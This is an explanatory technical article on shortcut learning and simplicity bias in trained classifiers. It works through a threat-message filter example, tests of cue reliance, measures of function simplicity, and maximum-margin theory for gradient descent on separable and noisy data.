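# Simplicity bias and shortcut learning in classifiers trained on noisy, non-separable data

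## Shortcuts, intended signals and how to tell which one a classifier uses

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained classifiers to rely on a cue that happens to predict the label in the training data instead of the property the task is about. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to "cow" or "camel", or a message to "threat" or "harmless". Engineers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's numerical weights until its answers match the labels. Because the labels don't include the reasons for the answers, the classifier can learn to use any property of the input that correlates with them. Simplicity bias is the related tendency of trained networks to rely on simple functions or cues when more complex ones would also fit.

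The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, which brought together failures that different fields had called dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. In one of its examples, a network detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. The network could recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

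Only some of the decision rules a network could implement fit the training examples, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same source, which statisticians call independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test data. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as the rules that work on i.i.d. test data but fail on shifted data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data, whereas the intended solution works on both.

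The paper's toy demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could have sorted the pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the label. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the right rule. The paper concedes that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

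A cue is any property of the input that is correlated with the label. Research papers usually call it a feature. The intended signal is the property that the task is about. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it can fail on other data.

### A filter for threatening messages

Suppose a messaging service wants to flag threats, and half of its training messages are threats. The word "kill" appears in 90 per cent of the threats and 10 per cent of the harmless messages ("this heat will kill me"). The service wants to detect intent, which no single word can establish. Five weaker signs indicate intent: the message addresses a particular person, fixes a time or place, mentions a weapon, brings up a grievance, or sets a condition. Each of these signs appears in 80 per cent of threats and 20 per cent of harmless messages, and all six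 cues, including "kill", err independently of one another.

A filter that uses only the keyword is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that flags any message with at least three of the five signs is right 94.2 per cent of the time. These invented numbers illustrate how several weak cues can beat one strong, easily detected cue, but only in combination.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the cue, used alone, gives the right label in the training data, which is 90 per cent of the time for the keyword. Availability is how easily a given model can extract and use the cue, whatever its predictivity, and it depends on the model as well as the data. For example, a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut in the star-and-moon pictures, because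 it applies the same pattern detectors all over an image.

The simplest filter that combines the six cues is linear. It multiplies a list of cues $x$, each +1 if present and −1 if absent, by a list of weights $w$, and flags the message if the score $w^\top x$ is positive. Suppose the keyword has weight 2 and each sign has weight 1. The message "Be at the car park at nine or I'll bring the bat" lacks the keyword but shows every sign except a grievance, so its score is −2 + 4 − 1 = 1, and the filter flags it. The margin of an example is $y\,w^\top x$, where $y$ is +1 for a threat and −1 for a harmless message. It is positive exactly when the filter gets the example right. This message is a threat, so its margin is also 1. If the keyword had weight 4, the margin would be −1 and the filter would miss the threat.

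Training searches for good weights by making a loss small. The usual choice for two classes is the logistic loss, which Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, write as a sum over the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_n \log\left(1+e^{-m_n}\right),\qquad m_n=y_n\,w^\top x_n .$$

A margin of 1 costs 0.31 and a margin of −1 costs 1.31. Cross-entropy is the same loss extended to any number of classes, and neural networks commonly train on it too, with a score that comes out of many layers instead of one weighted sum. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

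$$w(t+1)=w(t)+\eta\sum_n \frac{y_n x_n}{1+e^{m_n}} .$$

The fraction determines how strongly each example pulls on the weights. It is 0.73 for an example with margin −1 and 0.007 for one with margin 5. Examples that the model already classifies comfortably therefore have almost no effect on further training, while those it gets wrong continue to change the weights.

Training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin. The loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, and the direction of the weights under gradient descent gradually approaches the maximum-margin solution. The data are not separable using the filter's six cues. "I'll kill you if you're late on Friday" may be a joke between friends or a threat, with the same six values either way, so the classes overlap and no rule based on these cues is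 always right. A large network that reads the full text may still separate the same training set, because almost no two messages are identical.

### Correlation, use and harm

A cue may be correlated with the label in the data, the trained model may use it, and using it may do harm after a distribution shift. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

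A word can predict a label without affecting it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of "the pizza was amazing" in reviews by people who happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Single-word statistics do not reveal this difference, and they can also miss a word that matters. "Not" might be equally common in threats and harmless messages, yet adding it to "I will hurt you" changes the label. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree, and that only knowledge of the task can identify which correlations threaten robustness.

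A feature can also correlate with the label without the classifier using it. If the keyword's weight is set to zero, "kill" is still right 90 per cent of the time in the data, but no decision depends on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, examined BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern in the training data, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10, meaning that its presence multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. Neither model relied on it. Three other cues for contradiction affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models had trained on the same data. A popular check is to train a model on only part of the input and measure how well it predicts the label. This can show that the part contains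 predictive cues, but not whether a model given the full input relies on them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given the full input still responded to changes in the rest of it, even when the cues were enough to predict the label.

Using a shortcut is not always harmful. With weight 2 on the keyword, the filter is right 96.8 per cent of the time, against 94.2 per cent without it, and no other rule based on the six cues does better. The keyword decides the outcome only when the signs split three to two. In those cases the majority of the signs is right 80 per cent of the time, so following the keyword improves accuracy as long as the keyword is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The filter would therefore still benefit from the keyword if a shift lowered its predictivity from 90 to 85 per cent. But on a gaming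 forum where half of all messages contain "kill", threatening or not, accuracy falls to 86.5 per cent, and the filter would do better to ignore the word.

Research papers often use the word "spurious" without separating these questions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found that very few papers used it in the statistical sense of "not causal". Most used it to mean that a correlation was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was not what a human would use, or was socially harmful. A non-causal correlation can still be reliable. For example, tides and moonlight both vary with the phase of the moon, so one can be used to predict the other.

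Some recent definitions of spuriousness include the shift between training and deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls part of the input spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides in training, but adds none in deployment. By this definition, "kill" is spurious for a filter that will be moved to the gaming forum, but not for one that stays where it was trained. That seems right, but it means that nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a feature is spurious.

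### Three tests of use

To test whether a model uses a cue, researchers either change the cue or select examples where it misleads. The table shows results for four versions of the filter that differ only in the keyword's weight. The filter ignores the keyword at weight 0, and at weight 6 the keyword outweighs all five signs combined.

| Keyword weight | Accuracy on i.i.d. test data | Accuracy after shuffling the keyword | Decisions that flip on editing the keyword out | Accuracy on conflict examples |
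|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 86.5% | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 66.4% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

In a **shuffling** test, the tester reassigns the keyword at random among the test messages, leaves everything else in place and measures accuracy again. The same number of messages contain "kill", but the word is no longer associated with the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call the result randomised accuracy. With two equally common classes, a fall to 50 per cent indicates that the model depends on the shuffled cue alone, and no change indicates that it ignores the cue. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also check that the model's scores fit the same pattern.

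*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead reports the ratio of the loss after scrambling to the loss before. It traces the method to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. The choice of measure affects how large the change looks. From weight 2 to weight 6, the drop in accuracy grows from 10 points to 40, while the ratio of error rates rises only from 4.2 to 5, because the better filter had so few errors to begin with.

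Shuffling can also produce implausible inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retired children in a shuffled table of personal data. The model has to extrapolate to such inputs because they are unlike its training data, so its errors on them are poor evidence of what it normally relies on. The paper recommends restricted shuffles that keep each new value plausible given the rest of the input.

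**Editing.** The tester rewrites individual inputs to remove the cue without changing the correct label, for example from "I'll kill you on Friday" to "You won't live past Friday", and records how the prediction changes. The logistic model converts a score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At keyword weight 2, a message with the keyword and three signs scores 3, a 95 per cent probability of being a threat. Without the keyword it scores −1, or 27 per cent, and the decision flips. For a message with all five signs, removing the keyword lowers the probability only from 99.9 to 95 per cent. The decision stays the same, so a count of flipped decisions would miss the keyword's contribution. Tests of abusive-text classifiers often swap identity words. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), for example, replaces "gay" with "straight" in "Some people are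 gay".

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the procedure, using one language model to write the edits and another to check that they preserved the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right label. They acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed, and that removing one cue often removes others that occur with it, so the measured change is an upper limit on each cue's effect. A null result may not mean that the classifier ignores a cue. On film reviews, the method found no use of any of the sentiment words tested, but the classifier can hardly have judged sentiment without them. The edits had to preserve the review's verdict, so presumably they replaced one word of praise with another.

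**Conflict examples** are those on which the shortcut and the intended signal point to different labels. In the filter's data, these are threats without "kill" and harmless messages with it. They make up a tenth of the data, so a model can fail on most of them and still have high average accuracy, as the filter with weight 4 does. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and reports accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. A network with standard training reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average and 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

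The test doesn't require editing the examples, but someone must already suspect the shortcut to form the groups. Low accuracy on a group can also have causes other than the shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed waterbirds on land, for example, and a group that small may be hard for other reasons. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use errors on conflict examples only as a first screen, and make the edits before concluding that a model relies on a cue.

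When experimenters plant the shortcut, the tests agree well. *HullProbe* (2026), a study of ship classifiers, recoloured hulls in photographs and counted how many predictions flipped. Across 35 set-ups, the flip rate and worst-group accuracy had a correlation of −0.97. No such check is possible on natural photographs, because nobody knows how much the classifier truly relies on the shortcut.

None of the tests sets a threshold for how much reliance on a feature is too much. The filter with weight 2 fails the shuffling test by 10 points, even though it is the best rule that the training data support. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of the statistically optimal classifier from that of the trained model and count only the remainder as shortcut bias. The filter with weight 2 has no shortcut bias by this measure. The filter with weight 4 relies on the keyword more than the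 optimal classifier does, which makes it less accurate than a filter that ignores the keyword, even on i.i.d. data.

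## What makes a cue simple

Simplicity bias could explain why a trained filter relies on the word "kill" more than the optimal classifier does, but only if we can tell which cue is simpler without looking at which one the network chose. Researchers have proposed several measures of simplicity, but Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus among them. Paren expects the measures to agree on most real data because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. They disagree on constructed examples, some of which resemble cues that real classifiers encounter.

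### The main definitions

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by counting the flat, or linear, pieces in a classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches from one class to the other. A cue is simple if a boundary with few pieces achieves the best accuracy the cue allows. For example, suppose a filter for threatening messages can see only their length. It needs one cut-off if threats are short and harmless messages are long, but two if threats are either very short or very long. Paren points out that the pieces are hard to count outside toy data.

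Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, look instead at how much of the input a network uses. An input is a list of $d$ numbers. A projection $P$ keeps the part of the input that lies along $k$ chosen directions, and $P_\perp$ keeps the rest. A network $f$ has their form of simplicity bias if $k$ is much smaller than $d$ and, for any two examples,

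$$f\left(Px^{(1)}+P_\perp x^{(2)}\right)\approx f\left(x^{(1)}\right),$$

while a second network trained only on $P_\perp x$ still classifies well. In other words, one can replace most of an input with the corresponding part of another example and the output hardly changes, although the replaced part contained enough information to do the task.

Their main theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU is an activation function, the function that a unit applies to its weighted sum, and it outputs $\varphi(z)=\max(z,0)$. In the data, the coordinates vary independently of one another once the label is fixed. The first coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold: it is at least $\gamma$ in one class and at most $-\gamma$ in the other, with $\gamma\ge 1$. No other coordinate can do that, but at least one separates the classes by a more complicated rule, for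 example by being near 0 in one class and near +1 or −1 in the other. The network is infinitely wide, and its starting weights let the hidden units change substantially in training. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges, and some technical conditions hold, it ends at

$$f(x)=\frac{\varphi(1+\gamma x_1)-\varphi(1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}} .$$

The formula contains only $x_1$, no matter how many other coordinates also separate the classes. A second theorem covers a narrower data set and networks whose hidden units barely change during training. In that setting, the other coordinates together separate the classes by a much wider margin than $x_1$ does, but the predictions still follow $x_1$. Both theorems assume that the simple cue is never wrong, whereas "kill" is sometimes wrong.

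Morwani and colleagues then checked the definition on photographs. They passed each image through ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, and trained a small one-hidden-layer network on its 2,048 outputs. For two classes of Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet, a single direction in those outputs was enough. The small network classified 93.1 per cent of images correctly. Its accuracy was still 89.9 per cent when everything outside that direction was replaced with values from another image, but fell to 49.5 per cent when only the value along that direction was replaced. Yet a second network, trained with that direction removed from the outputs, reached 91.4 per cent. On Waterbirds, the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, three directions were enough, and replacing the rest lowered accuracy only from 91.9 to 91.5 per cent. Because these are directions in ResNet-50's outputs rather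 than in pixels, one of them may represent something as complex as the shape of a fish. The Waterbirds figures also don't show whether the three directions represent the bird or the background.

Other measures look at how abruptly a function changes. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs, decompose the values into waves, and average the frequencies $k$, weighted by the strength $\tilde f(k)$ of each wave:

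$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)} .$$

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measure complexity by adding up all the rises and falls of the output along straight lines between training examples. Smooth functions score low on this measure. It is closely related to sensitivity, which is how much small changes in the input alter the output.

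Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measure a function's simplicity by its description length. The ideal form of this measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute that length, so they approximate it by writing the outputs as one string and applying a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated patterns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also base their theory of cue choice on description length.

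The last two definitions refer to a particular network. According to Paren, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) call a cue simple if a linear classifier can decode it from the network's hidden units before the network is trained. Availability, as Hermann and colleagues define it, is broader still, and even the size or colour of an image's background can affect it. It has no general formula, so experimenters have to manipulate or measure it case by case.

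### Where the definitions disagree

The table evaluates three awkward cues using the four measures that don't depend on a particular network. The first cue is the filter's keyword, coded as +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1. The second is a parity cue, where the label depends on whether ten particular bits out of twenty contain an odd or even number of ones. The third is a list of 1,000 random patterns of 28 black or white pixels, each assigned to a class without any rule.

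| Measure | Keyword multiplied by ten | Parity of ten bits | 1,000 watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | One, as before | Up to ten | Many |
| Directions of the input | One, as before | One (the sum of the ten bits) | Up to 28 |
| Sensitivity | Ten times lower | Very high | Moderate |
| Description length | Unchanged | About 17 bits, plus the general rule | At least 1,000 bits |

Multiplying the keyword by ten adds no information, but it has a large effect on gradient descent. After one step from zero weights, the keyword's weight under the usual coding is proportional to 0.8 (the 90 per cent of messages it gets right minus the 10 per cent it gets wrong), and each sign's weight is proportional to 0.6. The keyword then decides only the messages on which the signs split three to two, as in the best possible filter. Under the new coding, the keyword's weight is proportional to 8 and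 it adds or subtracts 80, while the five signs together contribute at most 3, so the signs never affect the decision. Longer training with small enough steps can undo this, because a keyword weight one tenth of that under the usual coding restores the old decisions, but a measure of simplicity that counts only pieces, directions or bits does not detect the problem.

The parity of ten bits takes one line to describe but is very hard to learn. Changing any one bit changes the label, and if the bits are random, no group of fewer than ten carries any information about it. *Neural Redshift* includes a related test where the label depends on the remainder when a sum of integers is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The three rules are equally short, but a smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster. A plain ReLU network learned the rule with divisor 10, but for the other two it could fit the training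 data perfectly and still failed on new examples. In these examples, how often the label changes predicts difficulty better than the length of the rule does.

Difficulty also depends on the architecture. Paren used parities to train multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, and Transformers, the architecture behind language models. The Transformers did better with noisy cues but did poorly on long parities, while the MLPs kept improving on long parities as the data grew. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation.

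Unlike the parity, the watermarks require a classifier to memorise a list of patterns but not to react to every pixel, since two random patterns differ in about 14 pixels. Marty and colleagues hid such patterns in a column of pixels beside handwritten digits and varied the number of patterns to control the cue's complexity. The count of linear pieces only partly measures this memorisation. If there are only 20 patterns, a single flat boundary can almost always separate the classes, however the patterns are assigned to them, so by this measure the list is no more complex than a keyword.

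In the fourth case, two networks read the same messages. One is a pretrained language model, and the other is trained from scratch on individual letters. Any measure computed from the raw text gives "kill" the same value for both. But the new network must first learn to recognise four letters in a row, and it starts with no representation of a grievance or a condition, while the pretrained model already has much of this. Marty and colleagues note that description length depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have prior knowledge built in. On that view, pretraining should make the keyword a little simpler and intent much simpler, narrowing the gap between them. It might also make new shortcuts simple, such as an angry tone. The contrast that Ravuru and Srivastava found between BERT and RoBERTa fits this account, but does not prove that pretraining caused it.

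No measure based only on the data can handle this last case, so availability is the most useful notion for predicting what a particular classifier will do. However, measuring availability requires experiments on that classifier or a very similar one.

### Does the bias come from the architecture or from training?

Many settings of a network's weights implement the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. If simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, almost any search through that space will tend to find one. Valle Pérez and colleagues examined this without training anything. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, and could implement nearly all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function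 came up. Had all functions been equally likely, hardly any would have come up twice. Instead, they estimated that the probabilities spanned 39 orders of magnitude, and all the common functions were highly compressible. This fits a bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate description length of the function and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function.

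*Neural Redshift* traces the preference to particular components. With random weights, practically all ReLU networks implemented simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, made complexity insensitive to weight size. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, kept complexity low. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while network width had no effect on it.

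These preferences carried over to trained networks. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images in which a handwritten digit and the intensity of a coloured band both indicated the number to predict. They controlled how complex the networks' functions tended to be by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. Networks learned the colour more easily when the constant was small, and the digit more easily when it was intermediate.

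In the 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to design the activation function. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, and either half was enough to predict the label. An ordinary ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was no better than chance (10 per cent) when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, a network still trained by gradient descent relied more on them. But if training went on long enough, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. Both architecture and training can therefore affect which cue a network uses.

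The best evidence for the role of gradient descent comes from Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Chiang and colleagues (2023) had drawn random weights until a network happened to classify all its training examples correctly. Such networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples at a time. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks of each kind and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. Using Chiang's starting weights, they also found little difference, with 83.6 per cent accuracy for trained networks and 82.8 per cent for random ones. But those starting weights were unusually large, so the loss became tiny as soon as a network had fitted the examples, and training nearly stopped. With standard starting weights, the trained networks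 reached 96.3 per cent, while the random ones did no better than before. Making the networks wider also helped only the trained ones, while making them deeper hurt both kinds.

Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so in this experiment the architecture accounts for roughly 33 points above chance and gradient descent for about 13 more. Those proportions may not hold elsewhere, since finding a fitting network by chance is feasible only with very few training examples. Peleg and Hein also measured accuracy on new images, not reliance on any particular cue. Still, the two explanations are compatible, and *Neural Redshift* explicitly allows for both. The architecture makes some functions much more common than others, and gradient descent is more likely to find some of the functions that fit the training data than others.

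### Why the same preference helps on some tasks and hurts on others

The argument that simplicity bias explains generalisation starts by counting functions. The number of functions with description length $K$ grows as $2^K$, so nearly all the functions that fit a training set are complex and give arbitrary answers on new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, worked this out for networks with seven binary inputs. If a network trains on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, $2^{64}$ functions fit perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. In random networks, however, the probability of a function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, which cancels the growth in their number, so complex functions no longer outweigh simple ones.

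Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias was responsible for good performance by weakening it. In tanh networks, a wider spread of starting weights makes complex functions more common. At the widest spread they tried, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. Networks with this spread made many more errors on simple targets than networks with a narrow spread, and both did badly on very complex targets. A wider spread also raised the error on two standard image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

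Peleg and Hein's result suggests the objection that large starting weights can also spoil training. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this. They combined how common each level of complexity was in random networks with how well functions of that complexity could fit the data. This combination closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, at both spreads. They accept that gradient descent may add other useful biases.

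The benefit of a simplicity bias depends on the target being simple, and wrong labels make the target less simple. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST training labels, the more strongly biased networks lost part of their advantage. Some tasks with clean labels also require functions that change abruptly. In a table of business records, for example, moving from Friday to Saturday can change the right answer completely. On 16 tabular data sets, Teney and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and that learned activation functions closed the gap by allowing sharper transitions. On an arithmetic task, learned activations made training about ten times faster. For image classification they gave almost no improvement, and one of them closely resembled GELU, a widely used smooth variant of ReLU.

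Shortcuts can cause trouble even when the intended signal is simple enough to learn, because a still simpler cue may fit the training labels just as well. Suppose "kill" had appeared in every threat in the training set and in no harmless message. The keyword rule would then be the simplest one that fits, and it would score perfectly on i.i.d. test data. Mingard's argument concerns only such data, so by its standard the rule would succeed. The filter would fail only after moving to the gaming forum, where the word is weak evidence of a threat. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends the opposite of Occam's razor for hard problems: if a task has puzzled engineers for decades, a simple solution that appears to work is probably a shortcut. Applying that advice requires knowing how hard the task is, which high accuracy on i.i.d. data cannot show.

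## Separable data and the maximum-margin classifier

We can determine from theory exactly which cues a linear classifier trained on separable data ends up relying on. Many weightings of the cues classify every training example correctly, but Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution. Among linear classifiers whose weights have a fixed Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares), this is the one whose smallest training margin is largest.

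### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem assumes separable data, a small enough step size and a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. From any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\,w^\top x_n\ge 1\ \text{ for all } n .$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. It points in the same direction as the maximum-margin solution. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The first term therefore eventually determines the direction of the weight vector, and only that direction affects which class the model predicts.

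Suppose the weights $w_*$ separate the data. Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of every $y_n x_n$, and each of these vectors has a positive inner product with $w_*$. Their sum therefore cannot be zero, so the gradient of the loss is never zero at finite weights. Since gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient to zero, the weights must grow without limit.

As the margins grow, the pull of an example with margin $m$, which is $1/(1+e^m)$, becomes almost exactly $e^{-m}$. An example with margin 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with margin 20. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 40, and the ratio rises to about 485 million. Nearly all further movement comes from the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors. The early steps become negligible next to this later movement, so the direction of the weights approaches a positive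 combination of the support vectors alone. In a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution has this property.

The same pull explains the logarithm. If the smallest margin is $\log t$, the support vectors pull with strength $e^{-\log t}=1/t$, and steps of size $1/t$ add up to roughly $\log t$. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

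### Perfect cues and noisy cues

Suppose two cues both predict the label $y$ perfectly, but one has the value $10y$ and the other $y$. Every example then has the margin $10w_1+w_2$. For weights of a fixed length, this is largest when $w$ is proportional to $(10,1)$. With $w=(10,1)$, the larger cue contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the margin and the smaller one 1 × 1 = 1, so the larger cue supplies 99 per cent of the margin. The two cues are equally predictive and equally simple by most of the measures in the previous section, yet the classifier would follow the larger one whenever they disagreed. Slow convergence makes no difference here, because gradient descent starting from zero takes this direction from its first step.

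If the larger cue is sometimes wrong, however, the maximum-margin classifier ignores it. Let the cue's value be $10z$, where $z$ equals $y$ in 900 of 1,000 training examples and $-y$ in the other 100. The margin is $w_y+10w_z$ on the 900 and $w_y-10w_z$ on the 100 conflict examples, so the smallest margin is $w_y-10|w_z|$. Any weight on the noisy cue reduces this minimum, so the maximum-margin solution uses only the perfect cue. A single conflict example would have the same effect as 100, so it doesn't matter how predictive the noisy cue is.

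During training, the noisy cue keeps some weight. Its contribution to the score settles at about ±1.1, where the weak pulls of the 900 examples balance the stronger pulls of the 100 ($900e^{-1.1}\approx 100e^{1.1}$). The perfect cue's contribution keeps growing as $\log t$, so the noisy cue's share of the score shrinks towards zero.

With several noisy cues, the perfect cue still gets all the weight as long as no weighting of the noisy cues separates the training set by itself. Any weighting of them then fails to raise the margin of at least one example, so including them lengthens the weight vector without increasing the smallest margin. But if some weighting $v$ of the noisy cues does separate the training set, adding a small multiple $\varepsilon v$ to the perfect cue's weight raises every margin in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the length of the weight vector grows only in proportion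 to $\varepsilon^2$. The maximum-margin solution will then always include some of the noisy cues. A separating weighting of the noisy cues usually exists when the input contains enough irrelevant detail.

### How maximising the margin can favour a shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use this to explain shortcuts that bring no statistical benefit. Their argument has four premises:

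1. In some tasks, the intended signal determines the label. For example, the hair visible in a photograph determines whether the right answer is "blond". The best possible classifier then has no use for a shortcut.
2. If a linear model can read the intended signal, the training data are separable, so gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution.
3. Inputs also contain many dimensions that have nothing to do with the label. In a finite training set, these dimensions can be used to pick out the few conflict examples individually.
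4. If the shortcut has a larger scale than the intended signal, it can take less weight to combine the shortcut with this irrelevant noise than to use the intended signal.

It follows that training can favour the shortcut even though the intended signal alone would bring the loss to zero.

Their data model extends the example above by adding noise. An input is $x=[Bz,\,y,\,\delta]$. The shortcut $z$ equals the label with probability $\rho$, $B$ sets its scale, and $\delta$ consists of $d-2$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The main experiment used 1,000 training examples with $d=300$, $B=10$ and $\rho=0.9$. The test data reversed the correlation, with $\rho=0.1$. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the linear model classified all training examples correctly, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$, but scored less than 40 per cent on the test data. It scored about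 90 per cent on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent on conflict examples. A classifier that relied more on the perfect cue than on the shortcut would have scored at least 50 per cent on both groups.

The model had nevertheless fitted the conflict examples in its training set, and the proof of the main theorem shows how noise makes that possible. With a single conflict example and 10,000 noise dimensions, a shortcut weight of $1/B$ gives a margin of −1 to the conflict example and 1 to every other example. Setting the noise weights to the conflict example's own noise vector, multiplied by its label and by 2/10,000, raises its margin by about 2, to 1, because the vector's dot product with itself is about 10,000. The noise in the other examples is unrelated, so their margins typically shift by only 0.02. The squared length of the weights is about 0.0004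 for the noise and 0.01 for the shortcut, whereas the perfect cue needs a squared length of 1 to give the same margin. New conflict examples have different noise, so the correction doesn't work on them and the classifier follows the shortcut.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this. Suppose fewer than a tenth of the $n$ training examples are conflict examples, the number $d$ of dimensions is large enough relative to the number $k$ of conflict examples, and the shortcut's scale exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt{d/k}$. Then, with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$, the shortcut contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the perfect cue does. A corollary shows that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

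The theorem does not cover the experiment because it requires $d\ge C_1 k\log(3n)$, and the constants in the proof make $C_1$ more than five million. With fewer weights than examples, the training set would need over 100 million examples, even with only one conflict example. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, but a rough calculation also casts doubt on whether the argument extends to the experiment. With $k$ conflict examples, the squared length of the weights in the proof's construction is about $4k/d+1/B^2$. In the experiment, with about 100 conflict examples and 298 noise dimensions, that is 1.35, whereas the perfect cue needs only 1. Some other mixture of shortcut and noise might have a smaller squared length. But the failure in the experiment may be due to the optimiser or to incomplete convergence instead of the Euclidean maximum margin.

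### Losses that keep margins equal

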